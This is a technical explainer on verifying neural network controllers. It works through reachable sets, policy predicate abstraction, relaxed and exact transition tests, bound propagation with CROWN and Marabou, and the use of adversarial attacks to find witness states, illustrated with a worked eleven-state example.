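# Adversarial attacks and sound bounds as two approximations of a neural network controller's reachable behaviour

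## What is the reachable behaviour of a neural network controller?

A neural network controller is a neural network that repeatedly chooses actions for a machine or a program. It takes the system's current state as input, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and selects an action. The action changes the state, which becomes the next input. Engineers use these controllers in aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots, and often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A controller's reachable behaviour consists of the states the system can enter, and the moves it can make, when the controller runs it from a permitted starting point. The controller is safe if none of those states is dangerous.

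Watching a controller work well for a while does not show that it is safe, because a dangerous state may come up only rarely. Computing the reachable states exactly is usually infeasible for systems of realistic size, so researchers approximate them in two ways. Sound methods compute a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some others. If no state in this set is dangerous, then no reachable state is. Attack methods search for concrete states in which the network makes a particular choice. The examples they find are real, but they may miss many others.

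### The closed loop

Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls the network and its environment together a neural feedback loop. At each step, the network receives the state and computes a score for each action, and the controller chooses the action with the highest score. The environment carries out that action, which produces a successor state, and the successor goes back into the network. The controller's choice is often easier to analyse using an action's margin, which is its score minus the highest score of any other action. Ignoring ties, the controller chooses an action exactly when its margin is positive.

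Not every action is possible in every state. The following pages largely adopt the definitions in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), which give each action a condition under which it is applicable. If the network selects an inapplicable action, the run stops. A popular alternative is to restrict the network's choice to applicable actions, but this makes the constraints a verifier has to solve substantially more complex. The paper leaves this alternative to future work.

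An action may also have more than one possible outcome. In one of their test problems, a version of the Blocksworld puzzle, an attempt to move a block can fail. Control engineers meet the same thing as disturbance. There the network usually outputs real numbers, such as a steering force, and does not pick from a list. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write the set of possible successors of a state x as

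next(x) = { x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) · δ : ε ∈ E },

where F describes how the system moves by itself, u(x) is the output of the network, ε is a disturbance from a known set E and δ is the length of a time step. Most of what follows concerns controllers with a finite list of actions, though the idea of a reachable set is the same in both settings.

Most of these networks are ReLU networks, which consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer omits the ReLU, and its outputs are the scores. Each ReLU is either "off" (output 0) or "on" (output z), and once we know which ReLUs are on, the whole network is a linear function. The number of combinations is a problem even for small networks. The largest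 networks that Vinzent and colleagues tested had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, but those 128 neurons already allow 2¹²⁸ combinations in principle.

### Safety as a question about reachable states

A safety property consists of a start condition, which describes the states where a run may begin, and an unsafe condition, which describes the states a run must never enter. The controller violates the property if at least one run, of any length, leads from a start state to an unsafe state. Otherwise, it is safe.

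Everett defines the forward reachable sets recursively: R₀ is the set of start states, and Rₜ₊₁ is the set of all successors of states in Rₜ under the controller. The system is safe if no Rₜ contains an unsafe state. Safety can also be checked backward, by starting with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adding every state from which the controller may enter the set. The system is safe if this set never includes a start state. Akinwande and colleagues combine both directions in one verifier. Besides safety, control engineers usually require that every run eventually reaches a goal. In systems with random outcomes, requiring that the system never reach an unsafe state may be too strict, so *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) specifies, alongside the start and unsafe states, the highest probability of reaching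 an unsafe state that the user is willing to accept.

### A system with eleven states

A small example makes these definitions concrete, and it is small enough to check by hand. The state x is an integer from 0 to 10. There are two actions:

- "right" moves the system from x to x + 2 and is applicable when x is at most 8;
- "left" moves it from x to x − 1 and is applicable when x is at least 1.

The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. The score of "left" is always 0, and the score of "right", which is therefore also its margin, is

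m(x) = ReLU(x − 5.5) + ReLU(5.5 − x) − 0.8.

The controller goes right when m(x) is positive and left when it is negative. Since one of the two neurons is always off, m(x) is the distance between x and 5.5, minus 0.8, so the controller goes left only near the middle of the line. A run may start in any state of A = {0, …, 4}. The unsafe states are U = {9, 10}, and the states in between are B = {5, …, 8}.

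| x | Group | ReLU(x − 5.5) | ReLU(5.5 − x) | m(x) | Action | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | right | 2 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | right | 3 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 3.5 | 2.7 | right | 4 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | right | 5 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | right | 6 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | left | 4 |
| 6 | B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | left | 5 |
| 7 | B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | right | 9 |
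| 8 | B | 2.5 | 0 | 1.7 | right | 10 |

The margin is also positive in states 9 and 10 (2.7 and 3.7), but "right" is not applicable there, so a run that reached either state would stop.

The recursion gives R₀ = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Applying the table to each state gives R₁ = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and applying it again gives R₂ = {4, 5, 6}. Every later set is also {4, 5, 6}, because 4 leads to 6, 6 to 5, and 5 back to 4. The reachable states are therefore exactly 0 to 6. None of them is in U, so the system is safe.

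A backward search from U confirms this. Only states 7 and 8 lead into U. The system can reach 7 only by going right from 5 or left from 8, and 8 only by going right from 6 or left from 9, but the controller makes none of these moves. The search therefore ends with {7, 8, 9, 10}, which shares no states with A.

### One decision and a sequence of decisions

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by laser distance readings and can go forward, left or right. The robot should never choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, even if the readings are slightly off. A verifier checks whether any input in a region around the obstacle reading produces the forbidden choice, and it needs no model of how the robot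 moves to do this.

Unlike an image classifier, a controller affects its own future inputs, so the answer for single decisions does not carry over to whole runs, in either direction. In the eleven-state system, a check of single decisions in the group B would correctly report a fault at x = 7, where the controller goes right and lands in an unsafe state, but no run from A reaches 7. Conversely, Marzari and colleagues point out that a controller can be robust at every step, meaning that small input errors do not change its choice much, and still violate safety after many steps because the errors add up.

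Sequences also take more computation to analyse than single steps. A constraint solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution, needs a description of the network in its input. A question about one step requires one copy of the network, while a question about a run of ten steps requires ten, with the output of each feeding into the next (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023, *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*). Even with one copy, the exact problem for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. In earlier experiments, Vinzent and colleagues used a solver to look for unsafe runs of growing length in Blocksworld with six blocks. Within the limit of twelve hours, it covered runs of up to six steps for the smallest network (16 neurons per layer) and up to four for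 the largest (64 per layer). These results don't show whether longer runs are safe.

### Why not list all the states?

Listing the states is the best method for the example above, because it takes eleven evaluations of the network and gives an exact answer. But the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Ten variables with eleven values each give about 26 billion states, and if the variables are real numbers, the states cannot be listed.

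Vinzent and colleagues tried the method on their benchmarks, using a program that ran the controller from every start state, followed all possible outcomes and recorded the states it had already seen. On Racetrack, a driving game on a small map with 1,000 start states, it verified each controller in less than a second. On every other problem it ran out of memory, with 4 GB available. One of these was a delivery task with one truck, ten locations and fifteen packages, which has more than 11.7 million start states. More memory would help a little, but the number of start states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

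Sampling a limited number of runs avoids the explosion. According to Akinwande and colleagues, industry uses it widely for this reason, though it gives no formal guarantee. Methods that do give one also scale poorly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), another paper from the same group, still describes scalability as the central obstacle, with the best solvers unable to handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

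### Abstract states and transition conditions

If there are too many concrete states to handle one by one, a verifier can group them into abstract states and treat each group as a single state. A, B and U in the example are abstract states. In general, one chooses a list of linear constraints, such as x ≥ 5 or x ≤ y, and groups together states that satisfy the same constraints. With k constraints there are at most 2ᵏ groups, however many concrete states there are. This method is called predicate abstraction, and it was used for ordinary software long before it was applied to neural networks.

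The verifier then needs to know which groups the controller connects. For abstract states P and Q and an action a, the transition condition holds if there is a concrete state s such that

1. s lies in P (the source);
2. a is applicable in s;
3. the controller chooses a in s;
4. the successor of s under a lies in Q (the target).

A state s that satisfies all four parts is a witness. In the example, the condition for going right from A to B has the witnesses 3 and 4, and the condition for going right from B to U has the witnesses 7 and 8. The condition for going right from B to B has no witness. "Right" is applicable in 5 and 6 and would lead to 7 and 8, which lie in B. States 5 and 6 therefore satisfy parts 1, 2 and 4, but the controller goes left in both.

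All four parts must hold for the same state. Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the three parts that do not involve the network with two variables x and y, each from 0 to 5, and the constraint x ≥ y, which creates two abstract states. An action that is applicable when x ≥ y lowers x by 1. It can lead from the abstract state where x ≥ y to the one where x < y, for example from x = y = 1, since x becomes 0. If a network with outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃ controls the system and the action corresponds to the second output, the third part adds the constraints n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃, along with constraints that tie the outputs to x and y through every neuron. This part accounts for nearly all the extra computation.

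Taking the controller into account can also make verification faster. A verifier that ignores the controller must allow every applicable action in every state, whereas one that includes it can drop the actions the controller never takes. In the benchmarks, this sharply reduced the number of reachable abstract states once the list of constraints was long enough. For long lists, verifying the system with its network took less time than verifying it without one. The networks were small, so this may not hold for large ones.

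Once the verifier has the transitions, it can search the abstract system from the groups that contain a start state. If it reaches no group with an unsafe state, the controller is safe. In the example it does reach one, because A leads to B and B leads to U. But the concrete system is safe, since runs enter B at 5 or 6 and only 7 and 8 lead to U. The abstract path is spurious, meaning that no behaviour of the concrete system matches it. The usual remedy is refinement, which here would mean splitting B into {5, 6} and {7, 8}.

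### Over-approximation and under-approximation

The path from A through B to U shows what grouping does. It keeps every real run and may add runs that do not exist. An over-approximation is a set or relation that contains everything that can happen and possibly more. An under-approximation contains only things that can happen, and possibly not all of them. If R is the true set of reachable states, then

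under-approximation ⊆ R ⊆ over-approximation.

For the eleven-state system, the reachable set R is {0, …, 6}. The set {0, …, 8} is an over-approximation, and it proves the system safe because it contains neither 9 nor 10, even though 7 and 8 are unreachable. The set {0, …, 10} is also an over-approximation, but it cannot prove safety because it includes 9 and 10. A simulation that starts at 0 passes through 2, 4, 6 and 5 and then repeats states it has already visited, so it yields the under-approximation {0, 2, 4, 5, 6}. This set also contains no unsafe state, but it is not strictly evidence of safety because the simulation did not cover the other start states.

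The distinction is older than neural network verification. Bruni and Gori (2024) present it in their lecture slides *Program analysis* through the work of Peter O'Hearn, who in 2020 proposed a logic for proving programs wrong as a counterpart to the classical logic for proving them right. Over-approximations suit proofs of correctness but produce false alarms, while under-approximations produce no false alarms but miss errors. A correctness proof can be vague about what happens along a path as long as it covers every path, whereas a proof of an error can leave out most paths if it is exact about the one it follows.

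Both ideas apply to whole sets of states and to single transitions. *VESPA* (2026), a method for decision-tree controllers, works with sets. It encloses the reachable states in boxes or similar shapes, splits each shape wherever the chosen action changes, and moves every piece one step forward. If the enclosure is slightly too large, the excess carries into the next step, and Everett warns that it compounds over time in a feedback loop.

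When states are abstract, a verifier can approximate the condition for a transition between them in two ways. It can replace the network with something simpler that allows at least the same choices, for instance by computing upper and lower bounds on the network's scores. It then accepts every real transition, but may also accept some that do not exist. Alternatively, it can accept a transition only if it finds a witness, meaning a concrete example of that transition. Every transition it accepts is then real, but it may miss some.

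A witness establishes only that at least one state in the source group has a successor in the target group. Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh (2005), in *Abstraction for Falsification*, distinguish two stronger kinds of transition, which they call "must" transitions. The first kind requires every state in the source to have a successor in the target, and the second requires every state in the target to have a predecessor in the source. Their example is a program that subtracts 3 from x, with the group x > 6 as both source and target. The transition is not of the first kind, since 7, 8 and 9 leave the group. It is of the second, since any number above 6 is the result of subtracting 3 from another number above 6. In the eleven-state system, going right from A to B is of neither kind, although 3 and 4 are witnesses to it, because 0 goes to 2 and stays in A, and nothing in A leads to 7.

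### Adversarial attacks

The search for witnesses can use methods from research on adversarial attacks, much of which developed around image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network's answer changes, such as a picture that a classifier mislabels after a few pixels are changed. Everett describes the minimal version, the smallest change to a given input that alters the predicted label. An attack is a search for an adversarial example. It usually follows the gradient of the network's scores, the direction in which a small change of the input has the most effect, and takes much less computation than an exact solver. For a controller, the attack searches the whole source group, rather than only inputs close to a given one, for a state in which the chosen action has a positive margin and the other parts of the transition condition hold. In the group B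 of the example, a successful attack on the transition to U would return 7 or 8. An unsuccessful attack would return nothing, which would not show whether a witness exists. Vinzent and colleagues decided their transition conditions with solvers and named adversarial attacks as one way to speed up the work. If an attack finds a witness, the transition exists and the solver is not needed to decide it.

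## How is the controller's transition condition over-approximated?

A constraint solver can decide exactly whether the controller moves the system from one abstract state to another, but it has to account for every neuron in the network, which is often too slow. Verifiers therefore use faster, relaxed tests that never reject a real transition but may accept one that does not exist. The transitions that pass these tests over-approximate the controller's behaviour.

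### Policy predicate abstraction

Vinzent and colleagues' method is policy predicate abstraction, where "policy" means controller. The user supplies the predicates, which are linear constraints that define the groups. In the eleven-state system, the predicates x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 9 produce the groups A (both false), B (only x ≥ 5 true) and U (both true). There is no fourth group because no state satisfies only x ≥ 9.

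The program starts with the abstract states that contain a start state and works forward. For each abstract state it reaches, it must find every possible successor, and in principle any abstract state could be one. To avoid testing them all, it sets the successor's predicates to true or false one at a time and uses small solver queries that leave out the network to find which values follow from the others. For example, if x ≥ 9 is true in the successor, x ≥ 5 must also be true. The program runs the transition test only on the complete assignments that this process doesn't rule out.

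An action may have several possible outcomes, and the program tests each one separately. In Blocksworld, for instance, moving a block has one rule for success and another for failure. The program continues after it reaches an unsafe group, because it may still prove that the start groups that don't lead there are safe.

### The exact test and its case splits

For an exact answer, the verifier translates the four parts of the transition condition into constraints. Each variable that the action changes appears twice, as x before the action and as x′ after it. To find out whether the controller can go right from B to B, the solver receives:

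- the ranges: 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 10;
- the source: x ≥ 5, and not x ≥ 9;
- the action: x ≤ 8 and x′ = x + 2;
- the target: x′ ≥ 5, and not x′ ≥ 9;
- the network: z₁ = x − 5.5 and z₂ = 5.5 − x, with y₁ = z₁ if z₁ ≥ 0 and otherwise 0, and y₂ = z₂ if z₂ ≥ 0 and otherwise 0;
- the choice: y₁ + y₂ − 0.8 > 0.

Apart from the two "if" conditions, all of this is linear. Each "if" is one ReLU neuron, and it forces the solver to consider two cases, neuron on and neuron off, with a different linear formula in each. Two neurons give four combinations:

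- If only the first neuron is on, the margin is x − 6.3, which is positive only when x is above 6.3. But the target requires x to be at most 6.
- If only the second neuron is on, the margin is 4.7 − x, which is positive only when x is below 4.7. But the source requires x to be at least 5.
- Both neurons are on only at x = 5.5, where the margin is −0.8.
- They cannot both be off.

No case has a solution, so this transition does not exist.

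Each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Solvers discard many cases early, because fixing one neuron often determines others or contradicts the remaining constraints, but this is not guaranteed to happen often enough. Vinzent and colleagues report that exact tests alone made their method infeasible in practice.

### Why a safe abstraction means a safe controller

Vinzent and colleagues state as a proposition that the controller is safe if the verifier has found all the transitions and no path leads from a group with a start state to a group with an unsafe state. In any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the real system, the step from s₀ to s₁ satisfies the transition condition between their two groups, with s₀ itself as the witness, and the same holds for every later step. The run therefore appears in the abstract system as a path of groups. If the run entered an unsafe state, the path would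 enter a group with an unsafe state, and no such path exists.

This argument requires only that the verifier keep every real transition. Extra transitions do not invalidate the proof, so the verifier can use a relaxed test to prove safety.

However, a controller can be safe even though its abstraction reaches an unsafe group. One cause is relaxed tests, because a path may then use a transition that does not exist. But this can happen even if the verifier tests every transition exactly. In the eleven-state system, the spurious path from A through B to U consists of two real transitions. The verifier looks for a separate witness for each transition, so the successor in one step (here 5 or 6) need not be the witness in the next (7 or 8). When the abstraction reaches an unsafe group, the verifier has therefore proved the controller neither safe nor unsafe.

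### Relaxed tests

The simplest relaxation is to check only some parts of the transition condition. If no source state in which the action is applicable has a successor in the target, the transition cannot exist whatever the controller does, so the solver never needs the network. Similarly, if the controller never chooses an action in the source, the verifier can skip that action for all targets. In group A, the margin of "right" is at least 0.7 in every state, so one such check rules out every transition by "left". The verifier can also check whether the action is applicable in any source state, or whether it is both applicable and chosen in any one source state.

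Vinzent and colleagues always ran the checks that leave out the network, because these never made performance worse. The preliminary checks that include the network could save time when the list of predicates was long and the groups were small. With short lists, the groups are large and queries about the network are slow, and these checks usually took more time than they saved.

Another relaxation keeps all four parts but lets the integer variables take any real value. The verifier can then use Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, which decides whether any real inputs and outputs of a network satisfy a list of linear constraints. If there is no real solution, there is no integer solution either, but a real solution may not correspond to any state of the system. Suppose the verifier describes group A by x < 5, which is equivalent to x ≤ 4 for integers. The controller always goes right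 in the actual states of A, which are 0 to 4. But the relaxed test accepts a move left from A to A, for instance at x = 4.9, where m(x) = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the controller would go left to 3.9.

When the relaxed test finds a solution, the verifier still needs the exact test, but it can simplify that test using bounds on each neuron's input, which Marabou computes while working on the relaxed problem. If the bounds show that a neuron's input is never negative in the region, its output always equals its input. If the input is never positive, the output is always 0. In both cases, the exact test no longer has to consider two cases for that neuron. For the move right from B to U, the target requires x ≥ 7, so z₁ is at least 1.5 and z₂ is at most −1.5. The solver therefore has no cases to split for either neuron.

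Branch and bound can also give an exact answer using only relaxed tests. If Marabou returns a solution in which all the integer variables have integer values, the solution is a witness and the transition is real. Otherwise, the verifier picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two. For the solution x = 4.9, one new problem requires x ≤ 4 and the other x ≥ 5. The first has no solution because the controller goes right everywhere below 4.7, and the second has none because x must be less than 5. The verifier therefore rejects the transition, as the exact test would. The splitting eventually ends because the variables have finite ranges, but it may take many calls to the solver.

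A witness found during this search confirms a transition, just as one found by an attack would. Unlike a failed attack, a branch and bound search that ends without a witness proves that none exists.

### Bounding the network's scores

Marabou still searches for solutions case by case. Bound propagation computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every input in a region, without splitting the problem into cases. If the upper bound on an action's margin is zero or negative, the controller cannot choose that action anywhere in the region, so the verifier can reject the transition.

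The simplest version uses intervals. It begins with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. To test the move right from B to B, the verifier can restrict x to the interval from 5 to 6, since these are the only states of B from which "right" leads back to B:

- x − 5.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 5.5) lies in [0, 0.5];
- 5.5 − x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(5.5 − x) lies in [0, 0.5];
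- their sum lies in [0, 1];
- m(x), which is the sum minus 0.8, lies in [−0.8, 0.2].

The upper bound of 0.2 is positive, so the test allows "right". But m(5) and m(6) are both −0.3, and m is no higher in between. The error arises because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. Reaching 0.2 would require both to output 0.5, but the first does so only at x = 6 and the second only at x = 5. The range contains every value of m, so the result is sound, but it is too loose to reject this transition.

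Linear bounds keep track of how the neurons depend on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method behind CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this kind. If the input z of a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. If the sign of z is known, no approximation is necessary, because the ReLU is already linear. For both neurons in the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper bound is 0.5z + 0.25, and

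m(x) ≤ 0.5(x − 5.5) + 0.25 + 0.5(5.5 − x) + 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.3.

The terms with x cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum. The verifier can now reject the transition without splitting any case.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons and replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. It then expresses the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate because each input is set to one end of its range. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, which the program can find by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. According to Li and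 colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The bounds are rarely as tight as in this example, and the errors usually grow with the depth of the network and the size of the region. The remedy is again branch and bound, this time splitting the region to tighten the bounds. In the example, even the interval method succeeds after one split at 5.5, because both neurons then have a known sign in each half and the upper bound in each is −0.3. On a graphics processor, alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. It often splits the input with the largest product of range and coefficient in the linear bound, because splitting that input is likely to help most.

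With more than two actions, the margin depends on the highest score among the others. The verifier does not have to identify the action with that score. To prove that the margin is at most zero, it only has to show that one other action scores at least as high as the transition's action throughout the region. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as regions, but an abstract state may have a slanted boundary such as x ≤ y. Li and colleagues handle this problem in stability proofs by taking a box around the region and proving that every point in the box either lies outside the region or satisfies the property. For a transition, the verifier would have to prove that every point in the box violates the source, applicability or target condition, or has a margin of at most zero.

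Exact solvers use these bounds too. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of the Marabou solver that by default computes CROWN-style bounds each time its search reaches a new combination of cases. Tighter bounds settle the state of more neurons, which leaves fewer cases to split. The solver can also produce a proof that no solution exists, which its built-in checker verifies.

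### Computing the possible actions in each group

A verifier can also analyze the network separately from the system's movement. For each group of states, it determines which actions the controller might choose in at least one state, then assumes the controller might choose any of them in every state of the group. This requires fewer checks of the network because the possible actions do not depend on the target.

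Using the action set adds spurious transitions, because the controller may choose an action in one state when that action leads to the target only from another. In the eleven-state system, the set of possible actions in B is {left, right}, since the controller goes left in 5 and 6 and right in 7 and 8. Going right from 5 or 6 leads back to B. A verifier that uses the action set therefore accepts the move right from B to B, although the controller goes left in the only states from which going right would stay in B. This happens even if the action set is exact.

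Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, applied this approach to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network had five hidden layers of 25 neurons, took four inputs, such as the relative altitude and the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and scored nine possible advisories. The program divided the states into box-shaped cells and used an existing network verifier to find the set of possible advisories in each cell. Because the aircraft's accelerations were random, the aim was an upper bound on the probability of a near collision. For a cell c, the bound is

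P(c) = max over a ∈ A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ ∈ Cᵢ of P(c′),

where A(c) is the set of possible actions, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ contains all the cells that outcome i might reach from somewhere in c. The formula assumes the worst action in the set and, for each outcome, the worst cell the aircraft might enter. Katz and colleagues identify these two assumptions as the sources of over-approximation.

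Smaller cells reduce both errors but require more calls to the verifier. The program therefore starts with a single large cell and splits only mixed cells, where more than one action is possible, down to a minimum size. Before each call, it runs the network on the corners of the cell. If the actions differ, the program can split the cell without calling the verifier. This method took 656 seconds on the full problem. Splitting every mixed cell along all dimensions, without checking the corners, took 2,500 seconds, and Katz and colleagues estimated that a uniform grid of the smallest cells would take 16,000 seconds. In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of corners per cell.

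A grid over the pixels is infeasible for controllers that take camera images as input. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway using images of 128 pixels. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that account for other variation. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs, whose ranges the verifier can divide into cells. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the analysis finds that a cell cannot lead to an unsafe one, every state in it is safe. If it finds a path to an unsafe cell, the result is inconclusive, because the path may exist only in the over-approximation.

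### The experiments of 2022

Vinzent and colleagues tested policy predicate abstraction on Racetrack, Blocksworld with six and eight blocks, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle, and a delivery task called Transport. Unsafe states included a crash into a wall, too many blocks on the table, a tile in a forbidden position, and a truck crossing a bridge with too many packages. For each task, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Each verification run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. They chose the predicates by hand, each comparing a single variable with a number, and kept adding more until the abstraction distinguished every concrete state.

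The comparison covers five ways of testing transitions. Z3, the exact solver in the table, is a general-purpose program not specialised for neural networks.

| Relaxed test | Exact test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Z3 | Finished in only a few cases |
| Marabou | Z3 | Much better, but still slow |
| Marabou | Z3, with known neurons fixed | Large gains in some tasks, such as Racetrack |
| Marabou | Branch and bound with Marabou | The fastest exact variant |
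| Marabou | None | Slightly faster still, but may keep spurious transitions |

The paper calls the version that relied on Z3 alone "hopeless". The decisive improvement was to stop using Z3 for any question that involved the network. With branch and bound, the exact answer took only a little longer than the relaxed one. This may be partly because the benchmarks' variables have small ranges and so need few splits. With large ranges, the exact answer could take considerably longer.

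How much the method proved depended on the task and the predicates. In Blocksworld, it proved all start states safe once the list included every predicate except those about the cost of moves. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe, many of them with shorter lists. The other 61 may be unsafe, or the abstraction may be too coarse to tell. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished all the concrete states, so the abstraction no longer reduced the number of states. Transport was very slow with short lists, because each question then covered a large region of the network's inputs.

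The comparison method was bounded model checking, which uses a solver to search for unsafe runs of increasing length. It worked well when there was a short unsafe run to find. In Racetrack, it found a three-step unsafe run for each network in 37 to 317 seconds. It also found a two-step run in the 8-puzzle for one of the smallest networks and a one-step run in Transport for each of the two smaller networks, though the second took almost six hours. But it was little use for showing that a controller is safe. Outside Racetrack, it never covered more than seven steps within the time limit, and for the largest networks in the 8-puzzle and Transport it could not rule out an unsafe run of even one step.

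*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method needs full access to the network, a formal model of the environment and predicates supplied by the user, and that most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks. Only the 2022 version needs user-supplied predicates, because Vinzent and colleagues added automatic refinement in a 2023 follow-up paper. With it, their method was the only one in their experiments that proved any controllers safe. The need for a model is harder to avoid, since no verifier can trace a run without knowing what the actions do.

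### What verifiers handle in 2025 and 2026

The tools for analysing a single decision have advanced a great deal since 2022, and their developers compare them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Alpha-beta-CROWN came first in 2026. It adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent and, when it splits a neuron into its on and off cases, adds this information to the bounds. The runner-up, vibecheck, also combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Developers at Stony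 Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The networks related to control are much smaller. One benchmark set, for aircraft collision avoidance, uses networks with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Another, for control system certificates, uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The taxiing controller with its image generator, also a benchmark, has about 203,000 parameters. For comparison, the largest controllers in the 2022 experiments had 4,096 weights between their two hidden layers.

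These figures do not directly show how large a controller a verifier can handle in a closed loop. Questions about image classifiers typically concern small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel. An abstract state can cover a large part of the input space, where many more neurons may be either on or off and the bounds are looser. A closed-loop verifier must also answer a great many such questions.

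The comparisons in the survey by Marzari and colleagues are closer to this use because they cover networks trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on the collision-avoidance benchmark. On the other tasks, tools based on bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew. This fits the experience of 2022, when the general-purpose solver was the bottleneck. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for whole runs, so progress on those is hard to measure.

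The proofs behind sound bounds usually assume exact real numbers, but the programs that compute the bounds round them. Ladner and colleagues note that a network's output can differ slightly between programs, depending on how and in what order they calculate it. These differences can change the verdict when an output lies very close to the boundary between two answers. For a controller, the risk is greatest in states where the margin is almost zero. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding when they run on an ordinary processor.

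## How can an attack find transitions the controller really takes?

A relaxed test can rule out a transition, but confirming one requires a witness, which is a concrete state from which the controller takes that transition. Policy predicate abstraction finds witnesses with constraint solvers, whereas an attack searches for them by running the network and following its gradient.

### The proposal and what became of it

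The idea goes back to a 2021 workshop paper, in which Vinzent and colleagues planned to use adversarial attacks "to under-approximate transition conditions". A 2022 summary of Vinzent's doctoral project adds that the verifier would still call the solver whenever the attack fails. Vinzent and colleagues also suggest that robustness guarantees might prove that no witness exists, but such a guarantee is a sound bound, not an attack. Both texts cite a paper on image classifiers by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy as an example of an attack, but neither explains how to adapt the attack to transitions.

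None of the main follow-up papers reports an implementation. The 2023 paper on automatic refinement does not mention attacks, and neither does the 2026 paper on probabilistic safety or *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024), which deals with controllers that may choose only applicable actions. All three use Marabou to answer questions about the network, and they no longer list attacks as future work. The instructions for the group's public software, Vinzent's *PPAToolset*, list switches for several ways of encoding the solver's constraints but none for an attack. Vinzent's publication list at Saarland University includes no paper devoted to attacks either. Another group may have tried the idea.

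The most similar method in this line of work comes from *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It starts with a witness and a second state in the same group where the controller chooses a different action. It moves some of the witness's variables towards their values in the second state to find out which variables matter to the controller's choice. An attack could show that a variable matters by finding a change that alters the choice. But the method must also prove that changes to the other variables never alter the choice, which requires a solver.

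These papers therefore contain no measurements of how well an attack would work on transition conditions. Standard techniques are enough to construct one, however.

### From a ball around an input to a group of states

An attack on an image classifier usually starts with one picture and a limit on how far each pixel may change. The permitted pictures form a small region around the original, which researchers call a ball even when it is a box. The standard method, projected gradient ascent, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the score of the wrong label relative to the others. If a step leaves the ball, the method projects the new point back by replacing it with the nearest point inside.

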